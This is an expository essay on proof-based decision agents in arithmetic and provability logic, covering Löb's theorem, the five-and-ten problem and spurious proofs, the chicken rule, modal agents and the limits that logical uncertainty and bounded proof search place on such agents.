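# Computable Decision Agents That Reason Under Logical Uncertainty

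## How an agent can choose by proof, and what this leaves open

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its available actions. The usual rule is to calculate the expected payoff of each action and take the one with the highest. Textbook problems supply the payoffs in a table, so the agent doesn't have to work out what its actions lead to. A proof-based agent instead has a complete mathematical description of itself and its surroundings, and it chooses an action based on what it can prove about the results of its actions.

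Researchers became interested in such agents because an agent's environment may contain a prediction or a copy of it. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) traces this interest to updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed for cases where the environment may depend on the logical fact of what an agent decides, as well as on events the agent physically causes. Whoever writes a payoff table has to decide whether a copy's behaviour changes with the agent's, but an agent that reasons by proof can discover this itself if it can show that the same program occurs in two places.

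In their cleanest form, these agents are formulas of arithmetic. No computer can run them, and they hold no degrees of belief. It is an open question whether a real algorithm can similarly act sensibly before it has settled the relevant mathematical facts, without the failures that come with choosing by proof alone.

### Proofs inside arithmetic

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard list of axioms for the natural numbers. It contains the rules for addition and multiplication and a principle of induction, by which a property holds of every number if it holds of 0 and holds of each number's successor whenever it holds of that number. Although its axioms are about numbers, PA is strong enough to describe computer programs. In *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?*, Oberhoff (2024) treats mathematical logic as a study of computation first and arithmetic second, and demonstrates that PA can represent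 every computable function.

Arithmetic can describe proofs by coding them as numbers. A sentence is a finite string of symbols and a proof is a finite list of sentences, so each can be given its own number, called its Gödel number. A program can check whether a string is a valid proof of a given sentence φ, so PA has a formula for this check. "Some number codes a proof of φ" is then itself a sentence of arithmetic. It is written □φ, and □ is called the provability predicate. Whenever PA proves φ, it also proves □φ, because checking a particular proof is a finite calculation.

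In the reverse direction, a consistent PA cannot prove □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ is true", for every φ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this implication only for those φ that it also proves. When φ is an absurdity such as 0 = 1, □φ → φ is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* retraces Gödel's own outline of that result.

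The theorem matters for decision agents mostly as a source of proofs. If PA proves that φ is true whenever PA proves φ, then PA proves φ. Agents that act on proofs can meet this condition because they can make a sentence true by finding a proof of it.

The last piece of equipment is the halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers correctly, for any program, whether the program ever stops. No program can do this in general. Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who worked out much of the theory of these agents on the LessWrong forum, pointed out in *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* that having a halting oracle comes to the same thing as knowing everything PA can prove. To find out whether PA proves φ, ask the oracle about a program that lists all proofs and stops when it reaches a proof of φ. To find out whether a program stops, ask whether PA proves that it stops. If it does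 stop, PA has a "long and boring" proof that lists its steps one by one. If PA proves that it stops, then it stops, provided that PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. (Soundness is a stronger demand than consistency, which only forbids PA to prove a contradiction.)

### The naive rule and the five-and-ten problem

The obvious rule for an agent with these abilities is to prove what each action yields and then take the best one. If A() is the agent's action and U() is the payoff, the statement "If I take action *a*, I get *u*" becomes the implication A() = *a* → U() = *u*.

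The weakness of this method is its reliance on logical implication. An implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false, so any implication with a false first part is true. An agent takes only one action. For every other action *a*, "A() = *a*" is false, so any claim about what would follow from it is true, but only in this logical sense.

In the five-and-ten problem, this oddity becomes a failure. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write the problem as two short programs, the agent and the universe, each with access to the source code of both. The universe pays 10 if the agent takes the 10 and 5 if it takes the 5. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "taking 5 yields *x*, and taking 10 yields *y*", where *x* and *y* are each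 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

One would expect the search to find nothing and the agent to get 10 dollars. Let P be the sentence "taking 5 yields 5, and taking 10 yields 0".

1. Suppose that PA proves P. Then the agent, if it searches long enough, finds a proof that ranks the 5 above the 10, and it takes the 5.
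2. If it takes the 5, the universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half starts from "the agent takes the 10", which is now false, so the second half is true as well. Hence P is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 rest on nothing but the source code of the two programs, and PA can reproduce them. So PA proves □P → P.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

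This involves no logical error. P is true because the agent acted on it. PA also proves "taking 10 yields 10", which is consistent with P because PA proves that the agent will not take the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof: a valid proof that an action would turn out badly, valid only because the agent will not take that action. More thinking time does not help, because the agent found the proof only by searching long enough.

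A LessWrong post, *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, gives an even simpler example of the mechanism. Someone may drink a coffee, worth 1, or kill himself, worth −100, and he adopts the rule "if I can prove that I will kill myself, I do so; otherwise I drink the coffee". Under this rule, a proof that he will kill himself implies that he will, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The fault is easy to see here, because a proof that one will do something is no reason to do it. The five-and-ten agent has the same clause, but it is harder to spot because it takes the form of a comparison of payoffs. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry, *5-and-10*, gives an informal version: I maximise money, so if I were to choose the 5, the 5 would have to be the larger sum, and therefore I should choose it.

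Demski and Garrabrant concede that the agent above was rigged, with the 5 tied to finding a proof and the 10 left as the default. A more even-handed agent would collect a proved payoff for each action and take the larger, but its choice would then depend on which proofs it found first. Benson-Tilsen's derivation for such an agent shows where this dependence enters. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the 5. Then PA proves that it does not take the 10, and so also that taking the 10 yields 0. If the agent finds that proof, it takes the 5. So a proof that it takes the 5 would lead it to take the 5, and by Löb's theorem PA proves that it does. The doubtful step is the assumption that the agent finds that proof. There is also a genuine proof that the 10 yields 10, and the argument works only if PA can establish that the agent would find the spurious one earlier. If that step were always available,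 one could prove in the same way that the agent takes the 10, and PA would contradict itself. Benson-Tilsen's analysis locates the danger in the agent's knowledge of the order of its own search.

Looking at short proofs first works in the plain five-and-ten problem, but Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) shows that it can fail in other cases. In the paper's example, the agent receives its proofs from a separate program that is malicious by design. The program searches for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that anything else yields at most 5, although the alternative actually yields 10. Löb's theorem provides such a proof, by the argument described earlier. More worryingly, Slepnev points out that an agent can also find a spurious proof by accident. If the branch of the universe that yields 10 contains a long, pointless calculation, the intended proof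 has to work through it and becomes longer. The spurious proof stays about as short as before, because it doesn't need to establish what happens on a branch the agent will not enter. An agent that prefers short proofs then selects the spurious one. If the long branch yields 0 instead of 10, the same agent may choose correctly, but for a bad reason.

### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov, who developed these ideas with Slepnev, proposed a remedy: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." In the version now standard, the agent first checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it can, it takes that action at once. This instruction is called the chicken rule because Slepnev described it as "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses.

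*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) builds the rule into a complete agent. The agent uses the oracle only to learn what some formal system S, such as PA, can prove.

1. If S proves A() ≠ *a* for some action *a*, take *a*.
2. For every action *a*, find a payoff *u* such that S proves A() = *a* → U() = *u*. If some action has no such payoff, give up. (Slepnev's wording is "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".)
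3. Take the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

His test case is Newcomb's problem. A predictor has studied the agent and filled two boxes. Box 1 always holds 1,000 dollars. Box 2 holds 1,000,000 dollars if the predictor expected the agent to take only box 2, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The agent takes either box 2 alone (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). In Slepnev's program for the universe, the predictor is perfect because it runs A() to fill the boxes, and the universe runs A() again to determine the agent's action.

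The proof that the agent takes one box consists of two lemmas. The first is that S proves A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 2 → U() = 1,000. Both implications follow from substituting the same value for both calls to A() in the universe's code, without looking at how A works.

The second lemma is that S proves no other payoffs. Suppose S proved, for example, that A() = 1 → U() = 42. By the first lemma, it also proves that A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000. A payoff cannot be both 42 and 1,000,000, so S proves A() ≠ 1. But then step 1 makes the agent take action 1, so S has proved something false, which is impossible if S is sound. The same reasoning covers action 2. The agent therefore finds exactly two payoffs, compares 1,000,000 with 1,000, and takes box 2 alone. Slepnev at first concluded that S would be inconsistent, but corrected this to "unsound" when a reader objected. S would be wrong about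 what the agent does, but that need not produce a contradiction within S.

The agent does not carry out its threat in either lemma. Because of the rule, no sound system can prove that the agent will refrain from an action, so none can prove the empty implications on which spurious proofs depend. The agent is still deterministic, but the oracle keeps its determinism "just out of the formal system's reach", as Slepnev put it. He preferred this model to an earlier one that searched for proofs up to a fixed length, because that length was a "magic constant" that nothing in the universe program determines.

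Benson-Tilsen lists three drawbacks of the chicken rule. The agent appears to sabotage its own self-knowledge, it is unclear whether an agent free to rewrite its code would keep the rule, and the rule is not easy to extend to agents that work with probabilities. But Benson-Tilsen's main theorem gives the rule some support. It concerns agents that lack the rule and know their own search order. Given only the list of actions and the possible payoffs, the search orders that guarantee the best action are those that first test the highest conceivable payoff for every action. If an agent with such a search order could prove that it will not take some action, it would immediately assign that action the highest payoff, which has nearly the same effect as the chicken rule. Within this class, an agent must therefore play chicken in some form to be guaranteed the best action.

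Step 2 creates another kind of limit, because Slepnev's agent needs a provable payoff for every action and offers no solution when one is missing. In the discussion under his post, Slepnev admitted that he had a good account of "fair" problems, where easy proofs of this kind exist, but none for problems even slightly outside that class, such as a Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal payoffs.

### An agent that is a formula

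Nisan Stiennon, posting under his first name, wrote out the proofs behind Slepnev's model and removed the computer from it. In Nisan (2012), *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, the world and the agent are both formulas of PA. The model needs no oracle, because a formula can express provability directly.

Such an agent must refer to itself because it checks what PA can prove about its own choice, and the diagonal lemma allows this. For any formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence ψ such that PA proves ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝), where ⌜ψ⌝ is the Gödel number of ψ. ψ is in effect the statement that its own Gödel number has the property F. Gödel's sentence is the case where F is "not provable".

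Slepnev's slides *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals* give a small example in which someone offers an agent chocolate. Let A be a sentence that is true if the agent accepts, and U a sentence that is true if it gets chocolate. The world is defined by U ↔ A and the agent by A ↔ □(A → U), which means that the agent accepts if and only if PA proves that accepting leads to chocolate. Since U ↔ A is given, PA proves A → U, so A is true and so is U. In a reversed world, the agent gets chocolate only by declining, so U ↔ ¬A. Here A → U is equivalent to ¬A, and the agent's definition becomes A ↔ □¬A. If PA proved ¬A, it would also prove □¬A and therefore A, a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬A, which makes A false, and the agent declines and again gets chocolate.

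Nisan's agent has two possible outputs, C and D (for "cooperate" and "defect"). Its inputs are the Gödel number of the world formula and an index that tells it which player it is. The definition has four lines, and the first that applies settles the output:

1. If PA proves that the agent outputs C, output D.
2. If PA proves that the agent outputs D, output C.
3. If there are numbers *a* > *b* such that PA proves "output C yields *a*, and output D yields *b*", output C.
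4. Otherwise, output D.

The first two lines are the chicken rule for an agent with only two options, where a proof that it will do one thing is also a proof that it will not do the other. Nisan shows that neither line ever applies, under an assumption slightly stronger than the consistency of PA. If PA proved that the output is C, it would also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that line 1 applies and the output is D. That is a contradiction, so line 1 never applies if PA is consistent.

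The argument for line 2 needs one more step. Suppose that PA proves the output is D. Then PA also proves that the condition of line 2 holds, but it cannot conclude that the output is C, because line 1 comes first and PA cannot prove itself consistent. If we add the consistency of PA as a new axiom, Con(PA), the enlarged system proves that line 1 does not apply and that line 2 therefore outputs C. It then proves both C and D. So line 2 never applies as long as PA + Con(PA) is consistent. Anyone who believes that the axioms of PA are true has to accept that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, and this is a weaker assumption than the full soundness on which Slepnev relied.

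Since the first two lines do not apply, the output depends on the third. Suppose the world pays a fixed number *p* for C and a fixed number *q* for D. PA can prove from the definition of the world that output C yields *p* and output D yields *q*. If *p* is greater than *q*, line 3 applies and the agent outputs C. Otherwise, line 3 could apply only if PA proved a false payoff for C or D. But if PA proved that C yields both *p* and some other number, it would prove that the agent does not output C and therefore outputs D, and we have already ruled out such a proof. A false payoff for D fails in the same way. So line 3 does not apply, and the agent outputs D by default. The agent therefore outputs C exactly when *p* > *q*. The five-and-ten problem is a special case, in which the agent takes the 10 whichever letter the bill is attached to.

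The formula also cooperates with itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. The two players are the same formula with different indices, and the setup doesn't state that their choices will match. Nisan argues that PA can prove this by cases. If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, so line 1 makes both players output D. If PA is consistent but PA + Con(PA) is not, line 2 makes both output C. In the remaining case, a player outputs C only if PA proves that C gives it a higher payoff than D. The payoffs allow this only if PA proves that the choices match, and then the other player also outputs C for the same reason. The choices therefore match in every case, and PA can prove this without assuming its own consistency. It then proves that C yields 1 and D yields 0, so line 3 applies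 and both players cooperate. Because the definition treats C and D differently, Nisan also considered the game with the two labels exchanged. Both players again get 1, though this result was a conjecture until he added a proof in the comments.

### What the formula leaves open

Nisan's post ends with a list of open questions. Some concern how to extend the definition to more than two actions, infinitely many actions, real-valued payoffs, systems other than PA, and a Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal payoffs. Others are what counts as a decision problem and whether there is a theorem that this agent is optimal. Two more fundamental questions are how to make agents that are "computable algorithms rather than arithmetic formulas" and how to make agents that can reason under uncertainty.

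They look like separate projects, one for programmers and one for statisticians. In fact the first all but forces the second.

The formula has to be uncomputable. Nisan first described the function behind it as recursive, meaning computable, but withdrew the claim after an exchange with a reader. If a program computed the agent's output, PA could prove what the output is by listing the steps of the run. One of the first two lines would then apply and reverse the output, so PA would have proved something false. The chicken rule, with no limit on the length of proofs, therefore works only for an agent whose choice is not the result of any finite computation. Slepnev's version meets this condition by using an oracle, and Nisan's meets it because no program evaluates the formula.

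The same fact about PA removes nearly all of the agent's ignorance. For example, a program can compute the digit of pi at position 10 to the power 15 in a finite number of steps, so PA proves what the digit is, and an agent with unlimited access to provability knows it immediately. This holds for every finite computation, however long. The agent remains uncertain only about its own choice and about statements about infinitely many numbers that PA neither proves nor refutes.

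If a real algorithm searches without a limit for a proof that does not exist, it never acts. So it must give up at some point, for instance once it has tried all proofs up to a certain length. The simplest way to build such an agent is to add that bound to the definition and change nothing else. Slepnev's slides describe programs that do this as "almost" equivalent to the ideal version. But if every proof that reveals the digit is longer than the bound, the agent can prove neither that the digit is 7 nor that it is not.

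Suppose someone offers this agent a ticket for 1 dollar that pays 100 dollars if the digit is 7. Most people would buy it, because the digit has ten possible values, they have no evidence against 7, and a one in ten chance of 100 dollars is worth about 10 dollars. The oracle agent buys if the digit is 7 and declines otherwise. An agent that follows Slepnev's three steps with a bounded search finds no provable payoff for buying and gives up at step 2. If it uses Nisan's four lines instead, with "buy" as C, it falls back to the default and declines. It would decline even if the ticket paid a million dollars, because it treats all unproved statements alike, however likely they are. Making the agent computable creates uncertainty about the digit, and an agent that relies only on proofs has no way to weigh that uncertainty.

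This condition is called logical uncertainty. It is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not worked out. Empirical uncertainty, by contrast, is about facts that one's knowledge leaves open, such as tomorrow's weather. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difference with an idealised video game player who may not know which game he is playing, but who knows exactly what every sequence of button presses would do in any given game. He has only empirical uncertainty. A player with a finite mind can also have logical uncertainty, because he could have the game's full source code and still not know how it ends.

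Probability theory, the standard tool for uncertainty, does not apply here in its ordinary form. A probability distribution assigns weights to the ways the world might be, and the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. Suppose that the digit is 7 and that the agent is certain of the axioms of arithmetic. The axioms imply that the digit is 7, so it is 7 in every world to which the agent gives any weight. The sentence "the digit is 7" therefore gets probability 1, and the corresponding sentences for the other nine digits get 0. The sensible estimate of one in ten for each digit violates the rules of probability. Every other theorem must also get probability 1, however long its proof. Philosophers call the underlying assumption logical omniscience, which means that an agent believes all the logical consequences of its beliefs.

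The assumption causes a further problem for an agent that reasons about itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant wrote their survey, points out in its web version of the text that a logically omniscient agent that knows its own source code should also know its own action. Every other action then has probability 0. An action's expected payoff is an average over the cases in which the agent takes it, and the formula divides by the probability of taking it. For an action that the agent is certain not to take, the result is 0/0, which is undefined. This is the probabilistic version of the five-and-ten problem, in which a proof-based agent can prove anything about the action it avoids.

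Because of these difficulties, Benson-Tilsen wanted a theory of logical uncertainty, in which an agent need not know all the consequences of its beliefs from the start. Such a theory has to let the agent give "the digit is 7" a probability of one in ten until someone does the calculation. But it cannot discard the old rules entirely, because an agent that gave "the digit is odd" a lower probability than "the digit is 7" would be making a mistake it could notice without calculating anything. Logical inductors, computable processes that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and revise them over time, are the most developed attempt to meet both demands. It is less clear whether they also help an agent choose. MIRI warns that an agent without logical omniscience may still run into the five-and-ten problem, since it can be confident about which action it will take without having proved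 anything.

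## The view that ideal proof search is the right target

Slepnev thought that when an agent that works with probabilities takes the 5 dollars, the fault lies in the probabilities rather than in the idea of choosing by logical consequences. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) describes an agent that uses a logical inductor and may keep taking the 5 because it never tests its low estimate of the 10. Slepnev replied in a comment that an agent with a halting oracle doesn't have this problem and doesn't even need the chicken rule, so the problem seemed to him to be "about the approximation, not the thing being approximated".

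This suggests first working out what a reasoner with unlimited time should do, then asking how a real program can come close to it. If an agent with unlimited access to proofs makes a bad choice, the cause cannot be a search that ended too early. Either the proof system is too weak for the problem or the agent's definition is wrong, and mathematicians can find out which. When a bounded or probabilistic agent makes a bad choice, it is much harder to tell whether its definition or its estimate was wrong.

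Researchers can also use the ideal to find possible repairs to the approximation. Another commenter under *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* proposed a logical inductor that respects the laws of propositional logic and gives probability 1 to everything already proved. An agent built on it would get Garrabrant's version of the five-and-ten problem right.

### From arithmetic to provability logic

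Slepnev's 2011 agent needed an oracle, and Nisan's was a formula of full arithmetic. Slepnev's 2014 post *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* describes both the agent and its world in a much smaller language, provability logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Provability Logic* defines this logic as a modal logic used to investigate what theories of arithmetic can express about their own provability predicates.

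Its formulas contain only letters that stand for sentences, the usual connectives ("and", "or", "not", "if"), the signs ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), and □, read as "PA proves". The formula ¬□⊥, for example, means that PA is consistent. The standard system is called GL, after Gödel and Löb. It adds two axioms to propositional logic:

- □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ): if PA proves an implication and its first part, it proves the second part.
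- □(□φ → φ) → □φ: Löb's theorem, stated inside the system.

It also has a rule for inferring □φ once φ is proved. The logician Robert Solovay showed that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every result of replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences. GL therefore proves every general principle about provability that PA can prove and this small language can express.

In GL, self-reference can be handled by solving equations. If every occurrence of the letter *a* in a formula F(a) lies inside a □, then there is a formula A, without the letter *a*, such that GL proves A ↔ F(A). Any two such formulas are provably equivalent, and A is called the fixed point of F. For example, Gödel's sentence solves the equation a ↔ ¬□a, whose fixed point is ¬□⊥.

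Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at MIRI, used this theorem to define agents and decision problems. The agent's formulas may mention the world only inside a □, so the agent can reason about the world but cannot run it. The world's formulas may mention the agent anywhere, so the world can run the agent. Under these rules, the equations always have a solution, and every agent takes exactly one action in every world.

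A program can also find that action by evaluating the formulas in stages, starting at stage 0. At each stage, □φ counts as true if φ was true at all earlier stages. Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so every □φ counts as true, as if PA were inconsistent and proved everything. The value of a formula without letters stops changing after finitely many stages. If PA is sound, this final value is the formula's actual truth value. A February 2015 post that links to *A primer on provability logic* presents an implementation of the agent.

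*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász and colleagues, 2014) had already applied provability logic to game theory. It introduced "modal agents", programs that cooperate if and only if they can prove certain formulas about their opponent. Berns's ModalAgents (2026) formalises these agents in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues call ModalAgents the closest prior work to their own Lean library, which covers agents with limited proof searches. ModalAgents keeps provability unbounded and has no notion of proof length, so it covers only the ideal agents.

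### The decision rule

Slepnev's decision-maker is a modal agent too. In Fallenstein's version of the rule, someone first ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst and puts the actions in a fixed order. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. For the best outcome, go through the actions in order. Take the first action for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome".
2. If there is no such action, do the same for the next-best outcome, and so on down the list.
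3. If PA proves no such sentence for any action and any outcome, take the first action in the order. This is the default.

Let Aᵢ mean "the agent takes action *i*" and Uⱼ mean "outcome *j* occurs". The agent takes a non-default action *i* exactly when, for some *j*, □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ) is true and the corresponding formula is false for every pair earlier in the search. All the letters lie inside a □, so a fixed point exists.

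In the five-and-ten problem, let T mean "the agent takes the 10". It gets 10 dollars if T is true and 5 if T is false. Suppose that the order puts taking the 5 first, which looks like the more dangerous arrangement. The search begins with these two checks:

- Does PA prove "if I take the 5, I get 10 dollars"? The agent gets 10 dollars only by taking the 10, so this sentence amounts to ¬T → T, which is equivalent to T. If PA proves T, the agent takes the 5.
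- Does PA prove "if I take the 10, I get 10 dollars"? This is T → T, which PA always proves. So if the first check fails, the agent takes the 10.

The agent therefore takes the 10 exactly when PA does not prove that it will: T ↔ ¬□T. This is the equation for Gödel's sentence, and its solution is ¬□⊥, so the agent takes the 10 if and only if PA is consistent.

The stages give the same answer. At stage 0, □T counts as true, so T is false. At stage 1, □T is false because T was false at stage 0, so T is true. Nothing changes after that, and the agent takes the 10.

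A program can calculate this, even though no program can compute the choice of an agent that plays chicken with unlimited proofs, because the program that runs through the stages is not the agent. PA can prove that the program prints "10", but it cannot prove that this output agrees with T. That step relies on the soundness of PA, which the programmer has to assume.

### Why the modal agent needs no chicken rule

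The first check above had the same effect as the chicken rule, although the agent's code did not include that rule. If PA had proved that the agent takes the 10, the agent would have taken the 5.

Likewise, with any number of actions, PA can prove that the agent will not take some action only if the agent gets the best outcome on the list anyway. Given such a proof, PA also proves that the action leads to every outcome, including the best one. So the agent's search ends in the first round, either on this action or on another that provably leads to the best outcome. The agent takes the action it has found and, because PA is sound, gets the best outcome.

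Slepnev first claimed that the modal agent's spurious implications are unprovable. Fallenstein corrected this in a comment under Slepnev's post on modal fixed points. Reversing the order of the actions in the example shows why the claim fails. The agent now checks first whether taking the 10 yields 10 dollars. PA proves this immediately, so it also proves that the agent takes the 10. PA therefore proves "if I take the 5, I get 10 dollars", which is as spurious as the implications in the original five-and-ten problem. But this implication does no harm, because the agent has already taken the 10. Fallenstein's corrected claim is that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious proofs. Another reader concluded that one need not eliminate all the spurious implications, "only the malignant ones".

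In the same discussion Slepnev wrote that he could no longer remember why they had needed the chicken rule. Fallenstein pointed out that the 2011 model looked for only one payoff per action, and guessed that the other formulation had not been obvious at the time. Demski thought the rule was still useful for agents that work with probabilities, where it prevents division by zero.

### How far the chicken rule is forced

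The modal agent does well partly because it starts its search with the highest payoff. Benson-Tilsen showed that agents with a known search order must start there to be sure of the best action, and also worked out what happens to agents that start lower. These agents test possible payoffs for each action, keep the first one they can prove, and then take the action with the highest payoff kept. Here, an action's first guess means the payoff that the agent tests first for that action.

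When there are two actions and no ties, the theorem implies that the agent takes the worse action exactly when the first guess for the better action is lower than both the first guess for the worse action and the worse action's true payoff.

Suppose the agent first guesses that it would get 0 dollars for taking the 10 and 5 dollars for taking the 5. Then the familiar argument from Löb's theorem works, because a proof that the agent will not take the 10 would make it keep the guess of 0 and so take the 5. If its first guess for taking the 10 had been 7, which is also wrong but higher than 5, the argument would have failed and the agent would have taken the 10.

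Three months later, in November 2014, Benson-Tilsen replaced this result with a more general one. The agent may now use any procedure, but it learns about the world only by asking an oracle whether PA proves that a given action yields a given payoff. The world is transparent, meaning that for every action, PA proves at least one payoff.

In outline, the proof considers an agent that would not take action *a* in response to a proof that it avoids *a*. If PA proves that this agent avoids *a*, then the agent does avoid *a*. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent avoids *a*. This argument does not depend on the utility of *a*, so it also applies in a world where *a* has very high utility, and there the agent does badly.

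Benson-Tilsen makes this precise by considering how the agent would respond to different patterns of answers. In the first pattern, the oracle answers yes to every question, as it would if PA proved that the agent avoids every action. The agent responds with some action. Each later pattern also corrects the answers about the agent's latest action, so that only that action's true payoff gets a yes. This continues until an action comes up for the second time, and Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent really takes this action. If the repeat comes before every action has appeared once, the payoffs of the missing actions had no influence on the choice, and any of them could have been the highest.

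So an agent that always gets the highest payoff in such worlds has to play chicken with every action in turn and then choose the best one. Only the order of the actions can vary, and it may depend on the payoffs the agent has already learned.

The theorem allows payoffs without an upper limit, so the search has no best outcome to start from, and the chicken rule can't be implicit in that starting point as it is in the modal agent. The theorem also requires the agent to decide for every pattern of answers, including patterns that never occur, and Benson-Tilsen conceded that this might be too restrictive. Finally, the transparency condition rules out many worlds with two such agents, because neither agent can prove that the other's oracle will not answer yes to everything.

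### What the modal agent can achieve

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* had already identified several obstacles to defining a best modal agent for games between programs. Fallenstein proved one negative and one positive result for a single agent facing a decision problem.

Both concern fair problems, in which any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome, however they chose that action. Fallenstein calls a problem provably extensional if GL proves that it is fair.

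The negative result goes back to an informal argument by the LessWrong user drnickbone. For any decision theory, one can build an "evil" problem that includes a calculation of what the theory would do when faced with that same problem. An agent that takes the calculated action gets the second-best outcome, and an agent that takes a different action gets the best. An agent that follows the theory therefore gets the second-best outcome, while a trivial agent that always takes some other action gets the best. The problem is provably extensional because the calculated action is fixed and only the agent's own action is compared with it. Hence no modal decision theory, including Slepnev's, does best on every fair problem.

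For every provably extensional problem, there is a true sentence φ such that the modal agent does as well as any agent can if it searches for proofs in PA + φ instead of PA. In Fallenstein's proof, φ states which outcome each action leads to. With this axiom, the agent can prove that the best action leads to the best attainable outcome. It cannot be misled by a proof that some action leads to a better outcome, because PA + φ proves only truths, so if the agent took that action, the better outcome would have to occur.

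A less tailored axiom would also work, if adding this one seems like handing the agent the answers. Let PA+1 be PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. For each provably extensional problem, PA+*n* is strong enough for all sufficiently large *n*. But no single *n* works for all such problems, because the agent that uses PA+*n* has an evil problem of its own.

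The order of "for every problem" and "there is an axiom" therefore matters, because Fallenstein did not prove that one agent does best on all fair problems. The theorem still supports the strategy of perfecting the ideal first, since it shows that every failure on a provably extensional problem comes from a proof system that is too weak. An agent that fails its own evil problem also may not be making a mistake. Fallenstein observed that if the agent had chosen differently, the result of the calculation inside the problem would have changed too, and the agent would still have got the second-best outcome.

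### Where the ideal agent falls short

Fallenstein also found a case where the modal agent's failure is harder to excuse. The agent can take a middle prize or try for the best one. Trying brings the best prize unless PA proves that the agent will not try, in which case it brings the worst. PA is sound, so it cannot have proved this about an agent that does try. Trying therefore always brings the best prize, yet the modal agent takes the middle one.

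The stages show why, assuming that trying comes first in the order of actions. At stage 0, PA counts as proving everything. The agent therefore tries, and it gets the worst prize because PA also counts as proving that it will not try. So "if I try, I get the best prize" fails at stage 0, but "if I take the middling prize, I get the best prize" does not, because the agent does not take the middling prize there. The agent therefore takes the middling prize at stage 1 and at every later stage. Since it tries only at stage 0, where it gets the worst prize, PA proves "if I try, I get the worst prize".

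In effect, the agent judges an action by imagining a situation in which PA is inconsistent and the hidden chicken rule has made it act. The agent has no sign of the error, since PA proves exactly one outcome for each action. The optimality theorem probably doesn't apply, because the problem refers to what PA can prove about the agent, and Fallenstein doubted that the problem is provably extensional. A stronger proof system would solve this problem, but one can write a similar problem for that system. Better approximations to ideal proof search would not remove the fault, because the ideal has it too.

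The agent also fails when PA proves too little. An unlimited search settles every digit of pi, but it cannot settle a sentence S that PA neither proves nor refutes. Suppose the agent must choose between two free tickets, one that pays 100 dollars if S is true and one that pays 100 dollars if S is false. Suppose also that PA cannot settle S even on the assumption that the agent picks a particular ticket. Then the agent takes its default ticket, however likely mathematicians think S is, just as the agent with a bounded search did with the digit of pi.

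In a comment on Slepnev's post, Demski suggested that the agent could look for provable lower bounds on an action's expected payoff instead of exact values. He thought this would work in many more cases, but noted that it didn't use the existing approaches to logical uncertainty. If the odds depend on an unsettled fact of arithmetic, the agent still needs a way to assign them before it can calculate an expected payoff.

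Slepnev was later less hopeful about the modal agent. He was still pleased with it and considered it a local peak among the available ideas, but he thought the approach went no further. He wrote that our world looks less like a modal formula than like a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule, and that this was why researchers had turned to logical inductors. He also thought the modal agent suited only a single player, because two of them in the same world would be unpredictable to each other, and neither would find enough provable consequences to choose an action.

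The commenter who proposed the repair to Garrabrant's agent also doubted how far the ideal could guide the approximation. Logical inductors are meant for decisions in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions lead to and must generalise from earlier cases instead. This seemed to the commenter to be a different kind of problem that would require new ideas.

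## The view that a limited proof search is enough

An agent can be run as a real program if it stops its search after a fixed amount of work. With only this limit added, the ideal agents give up or fall back on a default whenever they haven't found a proof. A better design limits the search and also changes what the agent looks for.

### Proofs that an action pays at least so much

The simplest agent of this kind searches for *t* steps. It looks for lower bounds on payoffs, as Demski had suggested for the modal agent:

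1. For *t* steps, list the proofs of PA in a fixed order. Whenever a proof ends in a sentence of the form A() = *a* → U() ≥ *u*, write down the action *a* and the number *u*.
2. When the time is up, take the action with the highest number on the list. If the list is empty, take a default action.

Suppose the highest number the agent has written down is *u*, for action *a*. The agent then takes *a*, so A() = *a* is true. Since PA is sound, the proved statement A() = *a* → U() ≥ *u* is also true. The agent therefore gets at least *u*, which is the best bound it has found for any action.

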